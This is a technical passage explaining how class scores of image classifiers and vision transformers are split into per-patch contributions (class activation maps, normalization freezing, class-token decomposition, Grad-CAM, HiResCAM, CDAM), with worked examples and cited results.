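In code, the fix is to mark the divisor as a constant before differentiating (`detach` in PyTorch). Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, do this for both layer normalization and the lengths in a cosine score. They warn that the code raises no error if a normalization layer is missed. A map that sums to zero still has a brightest point, so it can pass a test that checks only whether this point lies on the object.

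They also describe how easily a normalization layer can be left unmodified. The timm library of pretrained image models defines its own versions of these layers, so a change to the standard layer doesn't affect them. Nishankar and colleagues therefore replace each version separately and stop the program if any normalization layer runs unmodified. A simpler check at the classifier is to add up the contributions and the constants and compare the total with the logit.

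### Which published models have the exact sum

Papers tend to describe the end of a network only briefly, so readers have to get the order of operations from the code. *MaxViT* (Tu, Talebi and colleagues) mentions only average pooling "followed by the final classification head". In PyTorch's version, that head is a layer normalization, a linear layer, a tanh function and a second linear layer. A comment in the code points to Google's original implementation for an explanation of this design.

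Swin is simpler because PyTorch's code normalizes every final token, averages them, and applies one linear layer. The exact sum therefore holds for the normalized tokens.

ConvNeXt, a convolutional network from 2022, has the opposite order. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.convnext* pools, then normalizes, then classifies. According to the documentation of MMPretrain, another model library, the official ConvNeXt repository uses the same order for classification. Wightman (2022), in *timm/models/convnext.py*, makes this order the default to match the published weights, but adds a setting that normalizes first, "like most other nets". Some timm variants of ConvNeXt use that setting, so two models with nearly the same name can need different formulas.

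Some mean-pooled vision transformers normalize before pooling, and others normalize after. One model file on Hugging Face has an option, fc_norm, that moves the normalization from before the pooling to just before the classifier. Another always makes this move when mean pooling is switched on, replacing the normalization of the tokens with a new one for the classifier.

| Model | Steps after the last block | Exact sum without freezing | Exact sum with frozen scale |
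|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | pool, linear | Yes | Not needed |
| Swin | normalize tokens, pool, linear | Yes | Not needed |
| ConvNeXt, default | pool, normalize, linear | No | Yes, up to constants |
| ConvNeXt, normalization first | normalize cells, pool, linear | Yes | Not needed |
| Mean-pooled ViT, normalization before pooling | normalize tokens, pool, linear | Yes | Not needed |
| Mean-pooled ViT, normalization after pooling | pool, normalize, linear | No | Yes, up to constants |
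| MaxViT | pool, normalize, linear, tanh, linear | No | No, because of the tanh |

Karjauv lists Swin, ConvNeXt and MaxViT as mean-pooled models, but the proof that the logit is the average of the local logits covers only a head with a single linear layer. Given the heads in the table, it applies to Swin but not to the default ConvNeXt or MaxViT. The percentages for MaxViT cells inside and outside the object can still show what individual cells encode, but not how much each cell added to the class logit.

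MaxViT's tanh can be frozen too, by treating the ratio of its output to its input as a constant for each hidden unit. Arras and colleagues describe an equivalent rule, which passes each unit's share of the score through the nonlinear function unchanged. The sum is then exact again, up to constants, but the assumption is much larger. The smallest MaxViT has 512 hidden units, each with its own ratio, and unlike σ, these ratios affect which tokens look bright.

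Hidden layers in the classifier can also make single-cell scores less useful. Karjauv trained a ResNet-18 with a linear classifier and again with a three-layer one. Accuracy on whole images rose slightly, from 70.5% to 71.4%, but the share of object cells whose top prediction was correct fell from 52.8% to 16.3%. For a small vision transformer with mean pooling, that share fell only from 49.7% to 47.4%. Karjauv suggests that the hidden layers rely on combinations of features that exist only after pooling, and that a transformer's tokens are less affected because attention has already combined information across the image. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

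### What freezing leaves out

The scale depends on the image, so a token can change the score by changing the divisor, and freezing the scale misses this effect. In the example, token 2 has a frozen contribution of zero, but without it the other three tokens add up to (6, 2) and the score rises from 0.447 to 0.632. The score rises because token 2 had been lengthening the pooled vector without adding to w·z.

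The table compares the frozen contributions with three alternatives. In the removal column, setting the token to zero gives the same result as dropping it from the average, because rescaling the pooled vector doesn't change the score.

| Token | Frozen scale | Gradient times activation | Fall in score when removed | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.447 | 0.268 | 0.447 | 0.672 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.134 | −0.185 | −0.114 |
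| 3 | −0.224 | −0.268 | −0.280 | −0.584 |
| 4 | 0.224 | 0.134 | 0.170 | 0.474 |
| Sum | 0.447 | 0 | 0.152 | 0.447 |

For tokens 2, 3 and 4, gradient times activation comes closer to the effect of removal than the frozen contribution does. It equals the frozen contribution minus a correction, which is the score multiplied by the token's share of the pooled vector's squared length. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, which sum to 1, so the corrections add up to the whole score and the map sums to zero. The map shows how small changes to each token would move the score, but it does not divide the score among the tokens. Arras and colleagues describe the same trade-off for whole transformers, where gradient methods avoid simplifications such as freezing but explain the logit's derivatives rather than the logit itself.

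Shapley values let the divisor vary and still add up to the score, if the score with no tokens is set to zero. Computing them exactly for four tokens requires the scores of 15 combinations, and 196 tokens would require 2¹⁹⁶ − 1, so in practice one has to sample. Nishankar and colleagues sample 64 random orders of image segments, instead of tokens, on each of 50 images and use the results as a reference for judging other methods.

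Shapley values also give a lot of weight to combinations of tokens that would rarely occur in practice. Token 1 alone scores 1, more than twice the score of the full image, and that case gets a quarter of the weight in the token's Shapley value. A frozen scale uses only the divisor that the network computed for the actual image. This is a good reason to prefer it for describing one prediction, but not for predicting what would happen if part of the image were missing.

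Freezing matters less when explaining why one class beat another. The spread σ is the same for every class, so the gap between two logits is the difference map's total divided by σ, plus constants. If the constants are equal for the two classes, σ can't change which class wins. In the example, "cat" and "dog" both score 0.447 without the biases. The frozen difference map is 0.447, −0.224, −0.447 and 0.224, which adds up to zero because the classes tie. Gradient times activation gives the same four numbers because its correction is proportional to the gap, which is zero here.

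## Models that classify from a class token or by attention pooling

The formulas so far cover models that average their patch tokens. Many vision transformers instead classify from a class token, so their final patch tokens contribute nothing to the class score. Part of the score can still be divided among the patches, but only according to what each patch adds to the class token through attention.

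### Why the final patch tokens contribute nothing

Let h_0 be the final class token. The class logit is w·LN(h_0) + b, which does not depend on the final patch tokens h_1 to h_N. Its gradient with respect to them is therefore zero, so a gradient-based saliency method applied to the output of the last layer returns a blank map.

The class token receives information about the image only through attention. In the last layer, it attends to the patch tokens as they enter that layer, so the layer's updates to the patch tokens do not affect the prediction.

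Patch tokens have the same dimension as the class token, so w·h_i can still be computed for each one. In these models, the resulting grid is a probe of what each token encodes. It looks like a class activation map, but its values don't add up to anything the model computed.

*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) proves that such a grid can completely fail to reflect the decision. The proof uses a transformer with hand-picked weights that include a free parameter α. The class token gives the same logit whether α is positive or negative. Each patch's probe score rises with a quantity specific to that patch when α is positive and falls with it when α is negative, so changing the sign reverses the order of the patches from brightest to darkest. Because the weights are hand-picked, the proof doesn't establish how poorly the grid reflects the decision in trained models.

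### What the classifier finds in the patch tokens

In *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023) applied the classifier of trained models to every patch token at every layer and recorded the correct class's rank. They used five validation images per class from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with object outlines. In the last layer, the correct class ranked first for 60.7% of patch tokens in ViT-B/32, 67.0% in ViT-B/16 and 72.6% in the deeper ViT-L/16.

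The one mean-pooled model they tested had the lowest rate, 52.1%, although it is the only one whose final patch tokens make up the logit. The models also differ in their training, so pooling may not be the cause. Still, a high probe score does not show that the model uses the token.

Vilas and colleagues then changed what the tokens of ViT-B/32 could exchange:

- Blocking attention between different patches cut the rate from 60.7% to 0.12%, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would give.
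- Blocking attention between the patches and the class token left the rate unchanged.
- Removing the patches on the object lowered the rate for background patches from 56.2% to 38.7%.
- Removing the background patches lowered the rate for object patches from 71.9% to 44.7%.

Some of the collapse in the first result may occur because a transformer with no attention between patches is far from the conditions it was trained under. The third result is more informative. Many background tokens encode the class even with no object in the picture, which suggests that the classifier's weights partly reflect typical surroundings.

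New linear classifiers trained for each position and layer often recovered the class more accurately than the model's own classifier, but their scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered to the model's decision.

The probe works much less well on CLIP, whose class weights come from captions. Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, used it to label every pixel of an image with no further training. With ViT-B/16 and the 59 classes of PASCAL Context, the plain patch features reached an mIoU of 9.0%. This metric divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class by their combined area, then averages over classes.

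MaskCLIP removes the query and key matching from the last attention layer, so each patch keeps only its own value vector, passed through the layer's output matrix. This raised the score to 21.7%. The proposed explanation is that the pooled image vector is a weighted sum of these value vectors, so training on captions has already aligned them with text. In the original layer, the final patch tokens come from patch queries, which caption training never uses to produce the output.

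Newer work has kept the value vectors and looked for better ways to combine them. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (Zohra, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 13.4% on Pascal VOC from the plain final tokens of ViT-B/16 and 35.5% from value vectors alone. The score was 45.3% when patches exchanged information according to the similarity of their value vectors. Dropping the last layer's residual connection raised the plain tokens' score to 30.4%. *TDDN* (2026) treats the value readout as standard for both CLIP and SigLIP 2, because their training does not supervise the final patch tokens.

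The attention weight determines how much of a patch's value vector reaches the class token, so the patch's contribution is the product of the two.

### Splitting the last attention layer

Let c be the class token that enters the last layer. The layer normalizes all its input tokens. Let x_0 be the normalized class token and x_1 to x_N the normalized patch tokens. With one attention head, the class token becomes

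c′ = c + Σ_j α_j O V x_j, with j running from 0 to N,

where α_j is the attention weight that the class token gives to token j, V is the value matrix and O the output matrix. The MLP then gives the final class token, h_0 = c′ + MLP(c′).

Between h_0 and the logit there is usually a final layer normalization. With its scale frozen, it folds into the class weights. Let g be the average of w_d γ_d over all D positions, and let a be the vector with entries a_d = (w_d γ_d − g)/σ. Subtracting g here does the same job as subtracting the mean of the token. The logit is then a·h_0 + w·β + b, and filling in h_0 gives

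logit = Σ_i α_i a·(O V x_i) + a·c + α_0 a·(O V x_0) + a·MLP(c′) + w·β + b,

with i running over the patches from 1 to N. With several heads, the attention terms are sums over heads. Each term in the first sum is the contribution of one patch. The rest belongs to no patch:

- a·c, the score of the class token's old value;
- the part that the class token collects from itself;
- the MLP's output, which is a nonlinear function of everything collected so far;
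- the constants.

*TraceCLIP* (2026) uses the patch terms of one CLIP layer, summed over heads, as local features to compare with captions.

The four example tokens show how the terms behave. They are now the normalized patch tokens that enter the last layer, where V and O are identity maps, and there is no final normalization. The class token enters as (1, 0), and its attention weight on itself is 0.2. The class weights are still (1, −1) for "cat", with a bias of 0.25, and (0, 1) for "dog".

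| Token | Vector | Attention weight | Cat score of value vector | Cat contribution | Dog contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 0.2 | −2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | (2, 0) | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Sum | | 0.8 | | 0.2 | 1.2 |

After attention, the class token is (2.6, 1.2). Suppose the MLP adds (0.4, −0.2), making the final class token (3, 1). The cat logit is then 3 − 1 + 0.25 = 2.25. The patches contribute 0.2, the old class token 1, the class token's attention to itself 0.2, the MLP 0.6 and the bias 0.25.

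Attention weights alone don't measure how much each token contributes to a class score, because they ignore the value vectors. Token 2 has the largest weight but adds nothing to the cat score, while token 3, with half that weight, lowers it by 0.4. The weights are also the same for every class and never negative, so they can't show evidence against a class. Brocki, Binda and Chung (2023), in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, criticize raw attention maps for the same reasons. They instead multiply each token entering the last attention layer by the gradient of the class score, and describe the product as a first-order estimate of the token's contribution.

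The example also shows that the last layer can be misleading by itself. Its patches favour "dog" by 1.2 to 0.2, yet the model predicts "cat" by 2.25 to 1. Most of the evidence for "cat" was already in the class token when it entered that layer.

### Unrolling the class token through all layers

That old value is itself a sum. Each earlier layer added something from attention and something from its MLP, so the substitution can run all the way down:

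h_0 = c⁰ + Σ_l (attention output of layer l) + Σ_l (MLP output of layer l),

where c⁰ is the learned class token, which is the same for every image. Each attention output splits over heads and tokens as before. The direct contribution of patch i is therefore

Σ_l Σ_k α_i^(l,k) a·(O^(l,k) V^(l,k) x_i^l),

with l running over layers and k over heads. For ViT-B/16 and 196 patches, that makes 12 × 12 × 196 = 28,224 terms, or 144 per patch. The remainder now consists of c⁰, the MLP outputs of all layers, the class token's attention to itself, and the constants.

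Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, worked this out for CLIP models with 12 to 32 layers. They absorbed the frozen scale of the final normalization into CLIP's projection matrix and divided the normalization's constant equally among the attention terms. This shifts every patch's contribution by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which patches stand out.

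The sum is a useful map only if the terms left out of it matter little. To test this, they replaced those terms with their averages over the ImageNet validation images and measured zero-shot classification accuracy, where CLIP picks the class whose caption best matches the image.

| Terms replaced by their average | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 75.3% | 78.0% |
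| All MLP terms | 67.0% | 74.1% | 76.3% |
| Class token's attention to itself | 69.4% | 74.4% | 76.9% |
| Both | 67.3% | 73.9% | 76.3% |

Replacing the early attention layers with their average also had little effect, and accuracy fell sharply only when the last four were replaced. Gandelsman and colleagues concluded that these four layers produce most of the direct effect on the image vector. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) uses the same decomposition and likewise drops the class token and MLP terms, which it treats as generic or semantically neutral.

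These tests replace MLP terms with their averages, which keeps any part of a term that is constant across images. The small drops therefore show only that the MLP terms do little to tell images apart. The terms may still be large in a single logit, in which case the patch contributions won't add up to the score. The tests also change only the copy of an MLP's output that goes straight to the classifier. Later layers still receive the real output, so the MLPs themselves remain essential.

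The result does not carry over to every transformer. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) decomposes the output of a small class-token model trained on a number theory problem, and finds that all the attention heads together account for less than 15% of the variance in the logits. A map of patch contributions from such a model would leave out most of what determines its answer. Anyone applying the method to a new model should first repeat the ablations, which take little compute.

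For CLIP, the maps locate objects well. Gandelsman and colleagues took 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, thresholded each map and compared the result with the outline. All the methods they tested explained the same CLIP model.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (2016 rule) | 52.8% | 33.6% |
| Raw attention | 65.7% | 43.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 70.3% | 44.5% |
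| Chefer and colleagues (2021), gradients combined with relevance | 69.2% | 47.5% |
| Direct patch contributions | 75.2% | 54.5% |

Raw attention ignores the class but still does fairly well here, because most of these photographs show one main object. Good overlap with an object is also weak evidence that a map is faithful, since the model may have relied on the background.

Before thresholding, they subtract the average of the maps for all ImageNet classes from each map. This matters for comparing classes because each map then shows the difference from the average class, without the arbitrary shift common to all classes.

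Summing the terms by head instead of by patch gives a more direct test of whether they matter. Gandelsman and colleagues labelled each head in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 with the short descriptions that best matched its output. Some heads responded mainly to colour, others to shape, counting or location. One location head matched a photograph to "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the match came from the patches showing the Eiffel Tower.

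They then averaged out the direct contributions of all location heads on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where models tend to rely on the background. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Removing ten random heads gave 57.7% in the best of five tries. The gain was smaller for ViT-B/16, from 45.6% to 57.5%, and for ViT-H/14, from 37.2% to 43.3%. Averaging out the location heads thus changed predictions in the expected direction, an effect that a heatmap alone can't show.

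The method needs an ordinary vision transformer. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) points out that the formula doesn't apply directly to networks that compute attention within windows, grids or blocks.

### Direct and indirect contributions

Each term in the unrolled sum is a direct contribution, which a patch token adds to the class token and which then reaches the classifier through the residual connections alone. An indirect contribution passes through further layers before reaching the classifier. For example, a patch can change another patch's token, which the class token later attends to. It can also change the class token's next query, and so its next attention weights, or the input to an MLP.

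The unrolled sum includes these effects but credits them elsewhere. If token 1 passes its evidence for a cat to token 4 in layer 5, and the class token collects it from token 4 in layer 11, the map shows that evidence at patch 4. If an MLP turns evidence from several patches into one decisive feature, that feature is counted in the remainder. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) gives some idea of how much a class token depends on the layers below it. Using simplified replacements for the MLPs, it attributes a patch token's state at a given layer mostly to that layer, but the class token's state to many earlier layers.

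*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies direct contributions to models that answer questions about images in words. It explains each generated word by its logit. The newest text token replaces the class token, and the image tokens serve as the patches. The formula is the same sum over layers, heads and value vectors, restricted to the image tokens and with negative totals set to zero. It needs no extra pass through the network, because the model has already computed the value vectors and attention weights.

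They wanted a map that takes little compute because they use it during training, rewarding the model when a large share of the map falls inside boxes that people drew around the relevant part of the image. The reward therefore acts only on direct contributions, and a model could in principle earn it while evidence still affects the output indirectly.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that counting only direct contributions may not give the most faithful map, but they cite earlier work suggesting that indirect contributions are minor. They tested the maps by deletion and insertion on 1,000 captioned photographs, scaling scores between those of a blank image and the original. Deleting the brightest 30% of pixels lowered the score to 50.3, compared with 52.9 for the best rival, a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (lower is better). On insertion, where higher is better, the same rival was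 slightly ahead at 30%, with 45.7 against 45.2. At 15%, a different method led with 23.5 against 14.4.

The direct map performs about as well as methods that follow the whole network, which is some evidence that the dominant paths in this model are direct, but not that indirect effects are small in general. When Vilas and colleagues stopped patches from exchanging information, class information nearly disappeared from the patch tokens. The vectors that the class token collects therefore depend heavily on earlier exchange between patches, but a direct map attributes each vector entirely to the last patch the information passed through.

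### Attention pooling

Attention pooling is simpler, because the final patch tokens do enter the score. The pooled vector is z = Σ α_i V h_i, so with a linear classifier and no further layers,

logit = Σ_i α_i w·(V h_i) + b.

The contribution of token i is α_i w·(V h_i), and the contributions plus the bias add up exactly to the class score. With several heads, a token's contribution is the sum of its terms from each head, with that head's output matrix included. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) applies this to the CLIP models that end a convolutional network with attention pooling, where the sum includes one token besides the grid cells. A normalization or an MLP after the pooling adds the same complications as in a class-token model.

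The weights α_i depend on the tokens, but the split treats them as constants, much as a frozen scale treats σ. Suppose the learned query gives the four example tokens weights of 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6, and V again leaves the tokens unchanged. The pooled vector is then (1.67, 1.33). The cat contributions are 0.67, 0, −0.67 and 0.33, which sum to 0.33, and adding the bias gives a logit of 0.58.

Token 2 contributes zero, but dropping it and letting softmax redistribute its weight raises the sum from 0.33 to 0.5. In general, if S is the sum of the contributions, dropping token i, which has contribution C_i and attention weight α_i, changes S to (S − C_i)/(1 − α_i). A token with no evidence for or against the class can therefore still bring the score closer to zero by taking attention weight from other tokens.

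*Going deeper with Image Transformers* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2021) introduces CaiT, whose design falls between attention pooling and the usual class token. The patches first pass through ordinary layers without a class token. The class token enters only for the last stage, usually two layers, where it collects information from the patch tokens, which no longer change. In an ordinary vision transformer, the same weights have to both guide the exchange between patches and summarize the image for the classifier. Touvron and colleagues wanted to separate these competing tasks.

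This design also makes the logit easier to split by patch. Both class-attention layers use the same final patch tokens, so each patch has two direct terms per head, one for each layer. The class token starts as a learned constant, so its initial value contains no information about the image. CaiT also multiplies each layer's output by learned numbers, but these are the same for every image and can be folded into the weights. With the final scale frozen, the only image-dependent parts of the logit that don't belong to a patch are the class token's attention to itself and the outputs of two MLPs.

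## Gradient-weighted maps: Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Each method so far splits the class score using the formula of a particular classifier. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM instead take their weights from the score's gradient, so the same few lines of code run on almost any network. If a network ends in mean pooling and one linear layer, both reproduce the class activation map. On other networks, including most vision transformers, they can disagree, and neither always splits the score correctly.

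### Averaging the gradient

Zhou and colleagues could draw class activation maps for most networks only after replacing the final layers and retraining. *Grad-CAM*, by Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, leaves the network as it is. The method needs the derivative of the class logit s with respect to every number h_i,d in the grid, where i is the position and d the feature map, or channel. It then takes three steps:

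1. Average the derivatives over the N positions, which gives each channel one weight: g_d = (1/N) Σ_i ∂s/∂h_i,d.
2. Multiply each channel by its weight and add up the channels at each position: Σ_d g_d h_i,d.
3. Set negative values to zero.

Grad-CAM can explain any differentiable output, not only a class logit. Selvaraju and colleagues also used it to explain image captions and answers to questions about images.

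The Grad-CAM paper includes an example of how these maps can expose a shortcut. The researchers trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. It did well on other images from the same search but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test. The maps were bright over faces and hairstyles, and in the training images 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Accuracy rose to 90% after the researchers added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images the same. The improvement supports their reading of the maps, although more balanced training images might have helped regardless of what the maps looked like.

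### Multiplying position by position

HiResCAM drops the averaging. It multiplies each number by its own derivative and then adds up the channels:

HiResCAM value at position i = Σ_d (∂s/∂h_i,d) h_i,d

This is the gradient times activation of the section on normalization. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, by Draelos and Carin, proves that for mean pooling followed by one linear layer the choice makes no difference. The score of such a network is

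s = Σ_d w_d (1/N) Σ_i h_i,d + b,

so the derivative ∂s/∂h_i,d equals w_d/N at every position. Averaging N equal numbers changes nothing, and Grad-CAM's channel weight g_d is w_d/N too. Both methods therefore give w·h_i/N, which is the class activation map up to the constant factor 1/N. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet all end in mean pooling and one linear layer.

The two maps also agree when other layers follow the mean pooling, because each position still affects the score only through the average, and all positions affect the average equally. However, both maps can be wrong when one of those layers is a normalization layer, because their contributions then sum to zero unless the program holds the layer's scale fixed when computing the gradient.

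The maps differ when the classifier treats positions differently. Suppose the network flattens the grid into one long vector and applies a single linear layer, so that each position has its own weight vector w_i:

s = Σ_i w_i·h_i + b

The gradient at position i is w_i. HiResCAM assigns position i the value w_i·h_i, and these values sum to exactly s − b. Grad-CAM replaces each w_i with the average over all positions, w̄, and assigns position i the value w̄·h_i.

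The smallest example has two positions, one channel and no bias. The activations are 3 and 3, and the classifier's weights are 1 and 0, so the score is 3. HiResCAM gives (3, 0). Grad-CAM averages the weights to 0.5 and gives (1.5, 1.5). Both maps sum to 3, so checking the total would not reveal that Grad-CAM assigns half the score to the second position, which the classifier doesn't use.

Even the correct total was luck. Grad-CAM's total differs from the true one by Σ_i (w_i − w̄)·(h_i − h̄), where h̄ is the average activation vector, and this is zero in the example only because the two activations are equal. Other values do worse:

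| Activations | Weights | Score | HiResCAM | Grad-CAM before clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 1, 0 | 3 | 3, 0 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| 3, 1 | 1, 0 | 3 | 3, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| 1, 3 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 1.5 |
| 3, 3 | 1, −1 | 0 | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |

In the third row, Grad-CAM is brightest at the position the classifier ignores. In the last row, evidence for and against the class cancels in the average, so Grad-CAM produces a blank map.

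To compare the methods on real networks, Draelos and Carin built variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 that end in a single linear layer without mean pooling. They showed crowd workers pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps for 250 image-class combinations and collected 3,750 answers. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, smoother and more focused on the labelled object. For dogs, they judged the Grad-CAM map bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map bigger in 14%. A Grad-CAM map can therefore look better even when it misplaces evidence, probably because spreading credit over a whole channel fills in more of the object.

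The same spreading can also mislead. In two chest scans that Draelos and Carin show, Grad-CAM suggests that a model used the heart and the body wall to detect lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM stays within the lungs. Their proof covers only a single linear layer, and neither method has a guarantee for a network with several fully connected layers.

### Highlights where the network cannot look

In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built networks that cannot use the bottom of the image, so any highlight there must be an error.

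They first proved a theorem about an untrained network with one convolutional layer, max pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer's weights for the lower half of the grid are zero, and all other weights are random, with mean 0 and variance τ². If the network has V filters, with V greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at a position is at least

((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖

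Here h × w is the size of the grid before max pooling, h′ × w′ is its size after pooling, and ‖m‖ is the length of the image patch at that position, treated as a vector. The bound is positive wherever the patch isn't completely black, and it is the same whether or not the linear layer uses that position.

The theorem assumes random weights, so a channel's weight is as likely to be negative as positive, and the map averages zero before clipping. Step 3 of Grad-CAM then removes the negative values, so the clipped map must average more than zero. Grad-CAM evidently fails to separate used positions from unused ones in this network, but the theorem doesn't show how a trained network's maps would look.

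Taimeskhanov and colleagues therefore trained on ImageNet a version of VGG-16 whose last grid is 14 by 14. They fixed at zero all weights from the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer. Because convolutions overlap, the top five rows still depend on some pixels further down, so only the bottom 54 pixel rows, 24% of the image, cannot affect the output. The network is still a reasonable classifier, with 87.0% top-5 accuracy against 90.4% for the same network without the mask.

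They tested it on two sets of 100 images, each with an animal in the visible part and another of the same class in a hidden strip at the bottom. One set joins two ImageNet photographs, and the other comes from an image generator. Their measure is the L2 norm of the map inside the strip as a percentage of the L2 norm of the whole map. A map that is equally bright everywhere would score 49, and a correct map would score 0.

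| Method | What sets the weight of a channel | Joined photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | the gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ScoreCAM | the score when the channel masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | the fall in score without the channel | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | the average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | the average gradient, weighted by activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
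| Grad-CAM++ | positive gradients, weighted by higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | an optimization for each image | 32.7 | 32.0 |

EigenCAM, an eighth method, scored 51.7 and 55.8, no better than a uniform map. Every method in the table except HiResCAM gives each channel one weight for the whole grid. If a channel that responds to fur helps the classifier in the upper rows, the map also highlights that channel's response to fur in the bottom rows.

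XGradCAM is the most instructive failure because it was designed to satisfy conservation. Take the two-position case with activations 3 and 1 and weights 1 and 0. XGradCAM weights each gradient by its position's share of the total activation, which gives 1 × 3/4 + 0 × 1/4 = 0.75, so its map is (2.25, 0.75). The values add up to the score of 3, as conservation requires, but the unused position still gets a quarter of the credit. On the masked network, XGradCAM did slightly worse than Grad-CAM.

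HiResCAM's perfect result follows from its construction, since a weight of zero gives a gradient of zero. But its maps are blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% has no effect on the network's output. The pixels in between affect the upper cells through the overlapping convolutions, so HiResCAM shows their influence higher up. It correctly identifies which cells the classifier used, but not which pixels those cells depend on.

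### Where to take the gradient in a vision transformer

In a vision transformer, these methods treat the patch tokens as positions and the numbers in each token as channels. If the model normalizes its tokens, averages them and applies one linear layer, the proof by Draelos and Carin holds without changes.

In a class-token model, the final patch tokens have zero gradient, so the channel weights in step 1 are all zero and the map is blank. One workaround is to take the channel weights from the class token's gradient and apply them to the patch tokens. At the final layer, this produces the probe described in the previous section.

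The usual remedy is to move back one layer. MMPretrain's *CAM visualization* warns against using the output of the last block for these models. Its example for a 12-layer vision transformer uses the normalized tokens that enter the last attention layer, and the widely used pytorch-grad-cam library recommends the same layer. Those tokens do affect the score. The program removes the class token and arranges the remaining tokens in a grid.

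The map is no longer blank, but averaging the gradient there discards how much attention each patch received. Attention pooling is the simplest example, since it collects information from patches in the same way. In the earlier example, the four tokens had attention weights α_i of 1/6, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/6.

Let u_i be the cat score of token i's value vector, w·(V h_i), and ū = Σ α_i u_i the cat score of the pooled vector without the bias, which was 0.33. Let e_i be the match between the token and the query before softmax. A match of 0 for tokens 1 and 4 and 0.69 for tokens 2 and 3 produces these weights. A change in token i alters its value vector and also its match, so the gradient has two parts:

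∂s/∂h_i = α_i Vᵀw + α_i (u_i − ū) Kᵀq

The second part averages to zero over all tokens because the attention-weighted differences u_i − ū sum to zero. The first part averages to Vᵀw/N because the attention weights sum to 1. Grad-CAM's value for token i is therefore u_i/N, the same as if the model had used mean pooling. Multiplying each token by its own gradient instead gives α_i (u_i + e_i (u_i − ū)).

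| Token | Attention weight | Contribution with frozen weights | Grad-CAM before clipping | Gradient times token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | −0.08 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −0.67 | −0.5 | −1.21 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | −0.28 |

Grad-CAM makes token 1 twice as strong as token 3, although they affect the score equally in opposite directions. Gradient times token keeps the attention weight, but it also includes the effect of changing a token's match with the query. Token 3 lowers the "cat" score, and a stronger match would draw more attention to it, so its value drops to −1.21 and the total has the wrong sign. Holding the attention weights constant before differentiating splits the score exactly among the tokens.

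In the last layer of a class-token model, averaging over the patches removes the individual attention weights in the same way. Only totals remain for each attention head, such as its summed attention over all patches. A background patch can therefore look bright if its value vector scores well for the class, even if the class token gave it almost no attention.

### CDAM

Brocki and colleagues avoid this loss with their class-discriminative attention map (CDAM), the product of token and gradient from the previous section. The value for patch i is Σ_d x_i,d ∂s/∂x_i,d, where x_i is the normalized token that enters the last attention layer, so CDAM is HiResCAM applied to those tokens. For a photograph of mixed vegetables, the maps for "zucchini" and "bell pepper" each highlight the right vegetable, while most others get values near zero or below.

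Brocki and colleagues observed that patches with no attention always get a value of zero. Their derivation contained extra terms, from the effect of a token on the attention weights, and they had no theoretical reason for these terms to vanish. The terms don't have to vanish in general to explain the observation. The derivative of a softmax weight α_i with respect to its own match is α_i(1 − α_i), and the derivative of any other weight α_m with respect to that match is −α_m α_i. Both contain α_i as a factor, as does the formula for attention pooling, so the whole value shrinks to zero with the attention weight.

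They also found that tokens work far better after normalization than before it. This follows from the scaling argument for normalization layers. In the last layer, a patch token affects the class token only through layer normalization, so the gradient times the unnormalized token is zero for every patch, apart from the effect of ε. A CDAM computed from unnormalized tokens would therefore contain little more than rounding errors.

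CDAM's values don't sum to the score because the score isn't linear in the normalized tokens. A variant, Integrated CDAM, averages the gradients at 50 steps between all-zero tokens and the actual ones. Its values sum to the score for the actual tokens minus the score for zero tokens, apart from the error of using a finite number of steps. Both versions explain only the last block and the classifier, not how earlier layers computed the tokens.

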